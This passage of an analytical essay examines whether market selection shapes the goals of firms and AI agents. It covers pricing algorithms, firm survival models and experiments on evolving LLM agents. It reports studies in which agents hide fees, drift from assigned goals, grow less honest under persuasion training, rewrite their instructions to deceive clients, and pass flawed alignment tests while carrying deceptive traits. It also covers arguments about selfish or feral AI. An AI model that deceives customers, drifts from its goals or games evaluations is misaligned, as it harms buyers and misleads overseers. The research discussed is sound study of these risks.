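| High drops to 1.65 against low | 26.3 | 29.7 |

If the high algorithm never responds, a seller always earns more by switching to the low one. Both sellers end up with the low algorithm and earn less than before, and customers benefit. If the high algorithm responds by dropping its price to 1.65, the low algorithm still earns more than its rival, 29.7 against 26.3. But that is less than the 32.7 each seller earns when both use the high algorithm, so neither has a reason to switch.

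The direction of selection then depends on what sellers compare. A seller that copies whichever of the two local competitors earns more will choose the low algorithm, while one that compares its own profits before and after a switch will keep the high one. A vendor that serves both sellers also has reason to prefer the high algorithm, because it raises their combined profit from 54.5 to 65.3 and they may pay more for it.

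Which algorithm spreads also depends on how common each one already is. If sellers meet in random pairs and copy the type with the higher average profit, the responsive high algorithm spreads only once about a quarter of sellers use it. Faster turnover would remove it sooner below that share and help it take over above it.

### Reasons for doubt

Language models weaken the objection that learning takes too long, but the results still depend on how researchers design the programs and markets. Hadfield and Koh discuss research suggesting that learning programs collude because they explore too little, and that forcing them to explore more pushes prices back towards the competitive level. In Calvano's experiment, the profit gain also fell as sellers were added, from 85% with two to 64% with three and 56% with four. Most of the language-model experiments involve only two sellers, while an online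 marketplace may have dozens.

Rivals are another problem for collusive algorithms. Some critics cited by Fish and colleagues argue that competitors can easily exploit Q-learning programs. Calvano and colleagues found little room for this once the programs had finished learning, but left open whether a rival could exploit them during learning. A real competitor could also use a completely different program, whereas most experiments match two of the same kind.

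There is even less evidence about selection. The experiments show that some algorithms raise prices, and the German data suggest that many stations adopted such software within a few months. None of these studies measures how often sellers replace one algorithm with another, or whether algorithms that keep prices high stay in use longer. Without those measurements, nobody can calculate a takeover time for collusive pricing in a real market.

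If such algorithms do spread, they are misaligned with the public interest, since they generally do what their owners want at the expense of buyers. But agents with the profit prompt sometimes cost their owners money too, by charging more than a monopolist would, and they lost out to rivals with the undercutting prompt.

As with the hidden delivery fees, an owner has no reason to stop an algorithm that keeps prices high, and may not know how it does so. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and the reply was no. A seller could ask in good faith, believe that reply and still end up overcharging its customers.

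## Whether firms' goals are inherited and selected

It is hard to say what a seller's goal is when its pricing agent has arrived at high prices on its own, and almost any firm's goal is similarly hard to identify.

Suppose the owner of the phone-case company wants a steady income until retirement, the manager's bonus depends on this quarter's sales, the company's charter promises fair dealing, and the Sunday ranking keeps whichever agent earned the most. In most weeks, the same actions serve all these aims. The aims conflict when an agent hides delivery fees, which raises sales now but may lose the owner customers next year. If the manager notices the fees and leaves them alone, the company is in practice pursuing the manager's bonus. If nobody checks, it is pursuing weekly earnings, even if no one involved actually has that goal.

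The best evidence of a firm's goal is what the firm does when its owners' aims, managers' incentives, charter and routines conflict. By this test, a firm's goal can change when the firm hires a new manager or rewrites a bonus scheme, even if its name, owners and products stay the same.

### What a new firm inherits

Markets can select on goals only if new firms resemble the firms they came from or copied. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, notes that knowledge about how to run an institution passes vertically, from one generation to the next, and horizontally, between organisations. Firms have at least five such routes. The table is a rough guide based on reasoning, not measurement:

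| Route | What probably passes on | What probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Employees leave to start a firm | Routines they know well | The old firm's owners and charter |
| One firm acquires another | Staff, products, contracts | The acquired firm's owners and, before long, its bonus schemes |
| A rival imitates a success | Visible practices, such as prices | The reasons for them |
| Two firms share an investor | Targets for growth and payouts | Day-to-day routines |
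| A firm hires a rival's manager | Ways of working | Whatever depended on the rival's owners |

No route copies a whole firm, and most pass on behaviour more faithfully than goals. Imperfect copying of goals matters more when turnover is high. In the earlier example with two types of firm, 10% of the common type and 5% of the rival type closed each year, and new firms copied the survivors exactly. Suppose instead that some new firms copy a rival but end up with the common type's goal. Out of 100 rivals, 95 survive the year and about 10.6 new firms copy them. The rivals' numbers grow only if more than five of those copies, or about 47%, inherit the rivals' goal.

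If random closures raise turnover tenfold, only about 37 of the 100 rivals survive, and about 69 new firms copy them. At least 63 of those new firms, or 92%, have to inherit the goal to keep the number of firms with it at 100. The extra closures make no difference to selection when copying is exact, but they can stop it altogether when copying is imperfect, because far more of the next year's firms are copies.

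### Accuracy and patience

Blume and Easley partly support Friedman, finding that profit-maximising firms win when growth comes only from retained earnings. This result assumes that the firms' owners are equally patient. Suppose one owner earns 12% a year and reinvests 90% of revenue, while another earns 8% and reinvests 95%. After a year, each £100 in the first firm becomes £100.80, and each £100 in the second becomes £102.60. The less profitable firm grows faster because its owner takes out a smaller share of revenue.

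When firms can raise outside money, selection acts on the investors, and firms grow or shrink with the investors who back them. In one of Blume and Easley's simulated economies, an investor who always puts an eighth of its money into an inferior technology competes with one whose forecasts match the prices of the efficient equilibrium. The second investor takes over only if it starts with more than about 99.94% of the wealth. Below that, the first investor's mistakes move prices away from the forecasts, so the second investor invests badly too.

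Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. Survival in these markets depends entirely on patience and beliefs. All else equal, the market favours people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, provided they initially gave the truth a nonzero probability.

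Repeated bets on a fair coin show how this works. One trader knows the odds, another thinks heads has a 60% chance, and each divides its wealth between heads and tails according to its beliefs. Per toss, the accurate trader's log-odds of wealth rise on average by

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

This is the selection strength, and at this rate the accurate trader takes about 225 tosses to grow from 1% of the wealth to half. That is 225 years with one toss a year, but under four hours with one toss a minute. However, if the accurate trader spends 5% of its wealth after each toss and the mistaken one spends 2%, the mistaken one wins, because saving more adds 0.031 per toss to its growth rate, which is more than the accurate trader's advantage.

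This kind of selection does not depend on what traders want the money for, whether a yacht or a hospital. It can be very fast without affecting most goals, apart from how much people care about the future. In incomplete markets, other preferences can affect survival, and the market may no longer favour accurate beliefs. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) adds that whether less rational traders persist depends on how the types of trader affect one another and how the frictions they face differ.

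Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, measure a trading program's regret, which is how far its growth falls short of that of the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. A program survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. Even a program whose regret grows as slowly as the logarithm of time loses nearly all its share of wealth to a Bayesian program whose list of possible models includes the true one. If the list doesn't include the true model, the Bayesian program loses instead, however small its error. All these programs have the same goal, faster growth of wealth, so competition selects for skill in pursuing it.

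### Why firms that maximise payouts fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Friedman. In their model, earnings are risky and a firm that runs out of cash has to close. A firm that maximises profit, defined as the expected present value of what it pays out, eventually fails with probability one, while many other firms have a real chance of surviving indefinitely.

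Cash in reserve protects the firm, but its owners would rather have it now. Each extra pound adds less protection than the last, so at some level, called the barrier, another pound isn't worth keeping. The best policy is to pay out everything above the barrier and nothing below it. Since the reserve can never grow past the barrier, a long enough run of losses eventually uses it up.

As an example, take a firm that earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million. Its reserve earns no interest, and its owners discount future payouts at 10% a year. With average earnings m, variance v and discount rate r, Dutta and Radner's formula for the barrier is

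b = 2 ln(λ/θ) / (λ + θ)

where θ and −λ are the roots of (v/2)x² + mx − r = 0. Here θ is 0.085 and λ is 0.585, so the barrier is £5.74 million. A firm that instead pays out a fixed amount w each year, less than m, and starts with a reserve of y survives forever with probability

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/v)

The table compares three firms that all start with £5.74 million:

| Payout rule | Open after 10 years | Open after 100 years | Never fails | Present value of payouts |
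|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above £5.74 million | 72% | 2% | 0% | £10.0 million |
| £0.8 million a year | 73% | 47% | 44% | £6.4 million |
| £0.5 million a year | 85% | 76% | 76% | £4.4 million |

The payout-maximiser lasts 27.5 years on average. After ten years, its survival rate would be too close to that of the firm that pays £0.8 million to tell them apart. If equal numbers of each had started, the firms paying £0.8 million would outnumber the maximisers by about 21 to one after a century.

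The last column shows how investors limit a firm's freedom. They wouldn't put £5.74 million into a firm whose payouts are worth £4.4 million, but they might if the payouts were worth £6.4 million. Dutta and Radner show that a firm productive enough to beat the return investors require can use some of the surplus for other purposes and still raise money. This freedom disappears only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. The shorter the delay in copying, the less freedom remains, so AI could put more pressure on firms' goals by making good firms easier to copy.

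Faster business might have the opposite effect. Suppose AI let the firm do ten years' business in one, with ten times the average earnings and ten times the variance, while its owners still discounted at 10% a year. Holding cash would cost them less relative to the firm's earnings. The best barrier would rise to £15.2 million and the maximiser's average life to about 400 years, so selection against it would be much slower. If the managers kept the old barrier, the firm would last less than three years on average.

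The theories disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions:

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Profit-maximising firms take over | No outside finance and no random shocks; equally patient owners; correct forecasts |
| Traders with accurate beliefs take over | Claims on every future event; equally patient traders |
| Payout-maximising firms die out | Every option carries risk; failure when cash runs out; limited gains from a larger reserve; firms that differ in productivity and behaviour; no takeovers |

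Dutta and Radner's result is also about the number of firms. They mention a related model in which most firms aim to survive, but the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth. Their preliminary work suggested that neither outcome is guaranteed once firms compete for customers as well as capital.

### Cooperatives and foundation-owned firms

Worker cooperatives are a useful test because their members probably care about keeping their jobs as well as about profit, and several theories predict that cooperatives will fail more often than conventional firms. In *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, Burdín (2013) used Uruguayan social security records to follow 29,125 firms founded between 1997 and 2009, 223 of them worker-managed. Among firms that started with at least six workers, and after adjusting for taxes, worker-managed firms that were still open had a 29%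 lower risk of closing at any given moment than conventional firms (hazard ratio 0.71).

The advantage came from services, where the ratio was 0.54. Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport. Burdín set the size limit because Uruguayan law requires cooperatives to have at least six members, while most conventional firms start with fewer workers, and small firms close more often. The tax adjustment accounts for cooperatives paying no employer payroll tax on their members.

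Members might also keep a failing firm open to save their own jobs. If that were the main reason, the gap should have been widest during Uruguay's economic crisis of 1999 to 2002, but it was slightly wider in the boom of 2004 to 2007. Steadier employment accounts for about a third of the gap. Self-selection is harder to rule out, because unusually committed workers may choose cooperatives, and founders may choose industries where cooperatives do well. *Worker Cooperatives*, a secondary summary, also reports a lower risk of closure for cooperatives in other countries, including Britain, Canada and France, but self-selection could affect those comparisons too.

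Cooperatives were still less than 1% of the firms in Burdín's sample. They opened at a rate of about 10% a year and closed at 7%, while both rates were about 11% for conventional firms. At these unadjusted rates, cooperatives would take roughly 155 years to grow from 1% of firms to half. Since a higher failure rate can hardly explain why cooperatives are rare, Burdín suggests looking at the obstacles to founding and expanding them.

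Foundation-owned companies are closer to the survivors in Dutta and Radner's model. An industrial foundation is a non-profit body that owns a business. Its charter usually commits it to preserving the company, and it has no owners to demand dividends. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with other firms between 2003 and 2012. Of the foundation-owned firms, 1.5% closed or disappeared in a merger, compared with 2.8% of the others. The foundation-owned firms also financed more of their assets with their own capital (52% against 42%), as the theory predicts for firms that aim to survive.

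The ratio of those two rates is 0.54, but it isn't a hazard ratio adjusted for differences between firms, such as size. The average foundation-owned firm had 817 employees, compared with 38 for the average firm in the data. When Thomsen and colleagues compared only large firms, they still found fewer closures and mergers among those owned by foundations. The difference was not clear when they compared foundation-owned firms with family firms. Founders are also more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is thriving, so some of the advantage may predate the foundation's ownership.

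Survival rates would be even harder to interpret for benefit corporations, companies whose legal purpose includes a public benefit as well as profit. Shareholders can generally vote to adopt or drop that status, so a company could lose its public purpose, stay in business for decades, and still count as a success in a study of closures.

### Ownership rules that shield a goal

Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of their model, but they note that shareholders could remove a manager who hoards cash if a takeover fight didn't cost too much. Ownership rules can make a takeover impossible. A Danish foundation prevents one by holding the company's shares itself, while other companies separate voting rights from financial stakes.

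Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune described the terms that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. A trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. The vote ends if the holding company has fewer than three of the founders left in it for 90 days.

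Public shareholders therefore can't replace the board to get higher payouts or a different strategy. This blocks one of the main ways competition for capital changes a firm's goal. But customers can still go elsewhere, and investors who dislike the terms can refuse to buy new shares, so a goal that costs too much could still shrink the company. The rules also protect the people who choose the goal more than the goal itself, since trustees and founders can change their minds. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

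### Change inside the firm

Harré uses a form of the Price equation that separates selection between groups from change within them. The two can work in opposite directions. For example, the earlier company of twenty has five uncooperative employees who earn 12.5 each and fifteen others who earn 7.5 each, or 175 in total, while a second company has twenty cooperative employees who earn 200 in total. At the start, five of the forty employees, or 12.5%, are uncooperative.

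If each company grows in proportion to its earnings and nothing changes inside it, selection between the companies lowers that share by 0.8 percentage points, to 11.7%, because the cooperative company grows more. If the first company also hires and promotes people who resemble its top earners, in proportion to what they earn, that internal change adds 5 percentage points and the share rises to 16.7%.

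AI is likely to speed up change within firms much more than selection between them. Companies can revise their agents' instructions every night, while US establishments close no faster than they did when ChatGPT appeared. Suppose the twenty employees were agents, and the company completed four internal rounds before competition with the other company had any effect. If the uncooperative agents kept the same relative advantage, their share of the company would rise from 25% to 72%, while its owners and charter stayed the same.

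## What AI agents inherit, and experiments on selection among them

The company's twenty agents could change that quickly only if each new agent behaved like the one it replaced or copied. An AI agent has several parts that its owner can copy or change separately, and some probably affect its goals much more than others.

### What gets copied

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set by its training, which determine how it responds to any text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. The system prompt is the page of instructions that an agent reads before it starts work. Its tools are programs it can run, such as a price checker, and its memory holds notes and records from earlier tasks. The times in this table are rough guesses:

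| Part | How faithful a copy is | Where variation comes from | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact | The developer's next model | Months |
| Fine-tuning | Exact if the owner copies the file, looser if it repeats the training | New examples | Days to weeks |
| System prompt | Exact, or loose if a model rewrites it | Edits and rewriting | Minutes to weeks |
| Tools | Exact until someone updates them | New or changed software | Days to months |
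| Memory | Exact if copied, but many new agents start without any | Each agent's own experience | Every task |

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that a language model that only makes exact copies of its weights can multiply but not evolve, because selection requires differences between the copies. Hintze also tested populations of 100 tiny models that made small random changes to their weights whenever they copied themselves. The models competed at a simple block-catching game, and their average score rose from 50% to at most 60%, because most changes that had any effect broke the code that did the copying. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and twelve others acquired a change that switched mutation off.

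Hintze had much more success with a lineage that kept its copying code mostly intact and varied a string of 64 letters that controlled its moves. The lineage was playing perfectly after 107 steps. System prompts probably have the same advantage. An owner can reword a prompt many times without damaging the agent's ability to write or do arithmetic, since those abilities are in the weights.

Traits that selection doesn't preserve can disappear through copying errors. One of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts that had no effect on which copies survived, and after 300 steps 26 of them had changed. Suppose the phone-case seller's prompt includes a sentence about treating customers fairly, which doesn't affect weekly sales. If each rewriting has a 5% chance of dropping the sentence and never restores it, about 7% of prompts will still have it after 52 rewritings. That takes a year with weekly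 replacement, or 52 days with daily replacement. Faster turnover can therefore erode a goal even if competition doesn't act against it.

A developer can also train a new model on an old one's output, a method called distillation. Hintze trained a new model from scratch on two billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. After about two days of training on a powerful chip, the new model had recovered roughly a third of the original's lead over guessing on standard tests. Hintze measured knowledge and skills, not goals, which may transfer better or worse.

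Memory can pass on goals too. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a simulated stock-trading task. Most of the recent models kept to their assigned goal even under pressure to abandon it, but they often drifted when given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. If a firm upgrades to a better model but keeps the old agent's records, the new model could therefore pick up the old agent's drift.

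Some agents build up such records themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store interactions that earned good feedback and look up similar ones later. An agent that once sold a phone case with an exaggerated claim may make that claim again. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents can become less safe through changes to their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Models trained on their own output became less safe even when that output contained nothing openly harmful, and further safety training didn't fully undo the damage.

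### Many agents with similar goals

A market with thousands of agents may have little variation in goals if they all run on the same few models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can share strategies, biases and blind spots. Using several models helps less than it might seem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' answers correlate more with each other than with the correct answers, especially among larger models and models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore cautions that counting providers or model families can overstate diversity.

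*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models also make more uniform choices than people do when nothing rewards agreement. All this evidence concerns answers and choices, and nobody seems to have measured how much goals vary among deployed agents. It would be surprising if their goals varied widely when their answers are so alike.

This matters because the covariance term in the Price equation can't exceed the standard deviation of the trait times the standard deviation of the number of successors. Suppose a seller with 1,000 agents replaces them with ten copies of each of the best 100. The number of successors per agent then has a standard deviation of 3. If dishonesty, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of only 0.01 among the agents, one round of selection can raise its average by at most 0.03.

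Exact copying also uses up variation. The 1,000 agents have at most 100 different prompts after the first round, ten after the second and one after the third. From then on, replacing agents faster changes nothing until someone edits a prompt or switches to another model.

Similarity between agents also makes the takeover-time formula overestimate how long a strategy takes to become common. If one model tends to hide fees whenever its instructions stress low headline prices, every seller who uses it and writes such instructions will get an agent that hides fees. The strategy could then be common from the start, without spreading from one seller to another.

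### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues varied only the agents' prompts. All twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also rewrote the prompts of new agents. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero.

One market rewarded accuracy and another charged for tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market and the version with random replacement ten times, with these average results:

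| | Accuracy market | Token market | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for an answer | 100, minus 500 if wrong | 100, minus 1 per token | None |
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Original lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

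The accuracy market had the lowest turnover and the largest change in accuracy. It replaced 0.74 agents per round, or about 19 in 25 rounds, fewer than the 20 it started with. Random replacement removed about 48 agents per run, but neither accuracy nor token use changed significantly.

The payment rule explains how so few replacements could have such a large effect. An agent that is right with probability a earns 500a − 400 per round on average, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. An agent at the initial average of 37% loses 215 per round and lasts about five rounds, while one that is always wrong goes bankrupt in three. Agents that are right more than 80% of the time usually survive and supply the prompts for newcomers. As accuracy rises, bankruptcies become rare, so low turnover was partly a result of successful selection.

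In the token market, agents broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The average was still 160 in the last round, so many agents were losing money and turnover stayed high. This market replaced agents at almost exactly the same rate as the random version, but it ended with 10% accuracy, compared with 67% in the random version. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder, which never happened under random replacement. Since turnover was nearly equal, these differences came from which agents left and which ones newcomers copied.

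The random version doesn't prove that rewriting is neutral, though. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points (p = 0.039, or 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). If a bias in the rewriting caused the whole rise, and each rewriting had the same effect everywhere, the bias would explain about 11 of the 57 points gained in the accuracy market. In the token market, where accuracy fell, it would have pushed accuracy up.

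Pilgrim and colleagues compared the final rounds with the random version and attribute three of the four market changes to selection. The fourth, the rise in token use in the accuracy market, was too close to the random version to rule out chance. They didn't vary turnover under a fixed payment rule, so we can't tell from the experiment how much faster the agents would have changed if bankruptcies had come sooner.

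### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market never penalised wrong answers. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and are more often right, so removing agents that used many tokens also removed most of the accurate ones. Accuracy was a correlated trait, meaning that it changed because it was tied to token use, the trait that selection acted on.

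Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was about as strong under random replacement as in the two markets, so it came from how the model does arithmetic and not from selection. By the end, some prompts in both markets contained instructions that no person had written. In the token market, these included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while in the accuracy market they included instructions to double-check calculations.

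Accuracy and token use moved together in both markets, but not in a fixed ratio. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points as token use fell by 149. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by 57 points as token use rose by 131. Someone extrapolating from one market to the other would have got the direction of the change right but its size wrong.

The danger for owners is a correlation they don't know about. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an experiment in which other researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and the models became misaligned much more broadly. If pushy sales talk and disregard for customers were similarly linked, a seller who selected only for sales would get both. Every other seller using that model would probably get the same side effect.

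### The same rules with different models

An earlier experiment suggests that the base model can determine the direction in which a population of agents evolves. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which one agent gives away some of its resources and its partner receives twice the amount given. Everyone gains if all are generous, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. Agents could see how their partner had recently treated others. The experiment ran for ten generations. After each one, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions.

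Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, while GPT-4o agents became less generous and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. Starting conditions also mattered. In the three Claude runs that developed strong cooperation, agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs that did not.

The change came partly from selection and partly from deliberate redesign, because the agents knew that the richest half would survive and could plan for it. Vallinder and Hughes also didn't run a version in which survivors were chosen at random. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so some of the trend may have come from how Claude rewrites strategies.

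### Training and self-revision

Competition can also change agents without replacing any of them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two sales pitches, and twenty simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a variant, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with election statements and social media posts.

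The models usually became more persuasive and somewhat less honest. In the sales task, Llama trained with comments beat its original version in about 56% of comparisons. Real people preferred the trained version's pitches at nearly the same rate, in 520 of 925 cases. One pitch described a case for a Garmin watch as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material.

The increases in misbehaviour are mostly small in absolute terms, though they look dramatic as percentages. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in a thousand. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Misbehaviour rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of misbehaviour. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

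The direction of change depended on the audience as well as on the pressure to compete. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated customers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populist language increased again, but disinformation in election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

All these changes came from training. El and Zou discarded the losing pitches, a kind of selection among outputs, but the same model wrote the next ones. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training as the development of an individual and reserves the term "selection" for whole models that developers copy, modify or abandon. After training, every copy of a model inherits the new weights.

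*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that revise their own instructions, which resembles Lamarckian adaptation. Pairs of agents competed for contracts in fifty invented scenarios. Each agent knew its own real abilities and costs, but the client saw only the agents' claims. After one session, an agent read the transcript, considered what had gone wrong and rewrote its instructions. The researchers used six models, and GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor who knew the truth.

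When the researchers said nothing about whether lying was allowed, the results were as follows:

| Range across the six models | Before the revision | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84% to 94% | 90% to 98% |
| Turns containing deception | 36% to 64% | 48% to 78% |
| Contracts won | 2% to 10% | 20% to 48% |

The agents were already doing most of their lying before revision. Revision increased their success much more than their dishonesty, so better salesmanship may explain many of the extra contracts. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rival strategies can't displace it once it is common. A single revision can't establish that, especially without a population in which honest and deceptive agents compete to be copied.

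They also asked some agents to revise their instructions towards honesty. Gemini agents that did so won every contract and used deception in only about 40% of their turns. But they made more separate false claims per session: more than five, compared with fewer than four when agents revised their instructions without guidance.

### Behaviour, strategies and goals

A change of goal might show only in a new situation, like the difference between the two pricing agents that both charged £9.99. Pilgrim and colleagues gave their agents the same kind of sum every round. If the "silent calculator" stayed silent in a job where tokens were free and mistakes were dangerous, that would suggest a lasting disposition, but nobody has tested this. El and Zou tested their models on new products but kept the task and the measure of success the same.

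Ying and colleagues took instructions that agents had revised in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen agents won every time with instructions revised towards deception. Honesty-guided instructions worked less well for some models, and Qwen agents won 67% of the time with them. After agents revised their instructions without guidance, their private reflections showed an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns for Gemini and 60% for Qwen.

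A readiness to deceive that carries over to new situations fits the definition of a goal used here. But the instructions that transferred best came from agents the researchers had told to become more deceptive, so competition alone didn't produce them. The reflections are better evidence that the lying was deliberate, but the agents lied to win contracts, the goal the researchers had assigned.

Vallinder and Hughes likewise told every agent to end with as many resources as possible. Over ten generations the agents changed how they pursued that goal, for example by becoming more generous. In all these experiments, either competition changed behaviour or strategy while the assigned goal stayed fixed, or the agents had no stated goal concerning the market.

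*Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, found that every agent it tested drifted from its assigned goal under pressure, but much less when the prompt stated the goal strongly. After many loose rewritings, a prompt might still state the goal, but too weakly to limit drift in this way.

### Customers who check and developers who choose

The token market paid for wrong answers, which few real customers would do for long. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who chose among AI systems for factual questions and moved towards those that answered correctly. The most accurate system, Qwen3, received 58% of the questions in the second half of the simulation if it had been there from the start, but only 36% if it joined halfway through. A share proportional to its test score would have been 29%. The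 simulated users therefore strongly favoured accuracy, but an accurate system gained less if it arrived late.

Clients can do some of the checking by looking at an agent's reputation. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a job market in which clients weigh an agent's price against its record. Agents invested more in their skills when pay depended on the quality of the work, and less when the market published winning bids, because they then concentrated on undercutting each other. When every job needed the same skill, a single agent could dominate because it could do many jobs at once, which leaves less variation for later selection.

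Checking discourages only the false claims that buyers can detect. El and Zou's simulated customers couldn't examine the watch case, and the client in the bidding experiment never learned the bidders' real abilities. El and Zou note that real users can check claims and punish sellers who invent facts. That should weaken the pressure towards dishonesty in shops with reviews and easy returns, but probably much less in financial or medical advice, where a mistake may take years to appear.

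Deployed agents also depend on developers, who decide which model comes next. If a seller replaces prompts every week and the developer releases a new model every six months, prompts can go through about 26 rounds of selection between releases, almost the same number as in the arithmetic market. The new model may respond differently to prompts that worked well with the old one. It may also lack the correlation between traits that had influenced the results of selection, or have a new one.

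Developers choose models partly by testing them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this kind of selection, treating AI systems as collections of beliefs, each with a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Systems that scored well were more likely to supply the next generation. Deceptive beliefs, which score well but do harm, ended up as about 35% of the total when test scores were unrelated to true value, and disappeared when the two matched perfectly.

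Stronger selection made the population settle sooner, but the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% at every strength Eicher tried in the basic model. If real developers' tests have similar flaws, replacing models faster would bring the same mixture of good and deceptive traits to market earlier. In a more complex version with mutation, deception fell significantly only when the tests kept changing and the evaluators became better at recognising what was valuable.

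## Whether markets favour misaligned strategies

Premise 5, that competition favours misaligned strategies, is about the direction of selection, so evidence about speed can't settle it. Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about direction, mostly because they make different assumptions about who decides which agents to copy.

### The argument that selection favours selfishness

Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument has four steps:

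1. AI systems show variation, heredity and differential propagation, so natural selection applies to them.
2. Competition between companies and between states pushes them to give up control, so selection has more influence than anyone's intentions on which systems become common.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which here means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends.
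4. The mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature, such as returning favours and helping relatives, won't protect people from AI systems that no longer need them.

If all four hold, the most influential systems will be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Step 3 rests partly on the claim that an agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. The second agent can act honestly or cheat, whichever is more profitable, so it should do at least as well. But this assumes that customers can't tell the two agents apart. If some customers would pay extra for an agent that can't cheat, the restricted agent has an advantage.

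Step 4 mainly concerns systems far more capable than people. For today's markets, most of the weight falls on step 2.

### Domesticated and feral selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by not letting aggressive dogs breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which animals or AI systems to copy under domesticated selection. Under feral selection, the systems copy themselves without supervision, and a drive to survive and gather resources helps them spread. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AI could be a grave danger, but argue that so far developers still decide which systems to build, release and withdraw.

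Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition needn't erode safety if buyers and regulators demand it. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer in a competitive industry. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than aircraft or reactors, and that its developers understand its inner workings less well. They compare these developers to crop breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

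The distinction is a good reply to the claim that competition makes AI systems selfish by default, but it doesn't help much with hidden delivery fees. The phone-case seller fully controls which agents it copies, but because it ranks them by weekly earnings, it still breeds agents that cheat customers. Customers may never notice a hidden fee, unlike a plane crash, which makes the news. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. Domesticated selection favours whatever the selector measures and also changes correlated traits, as when accuracy collapsed in the laboratory market that charged for tokens.

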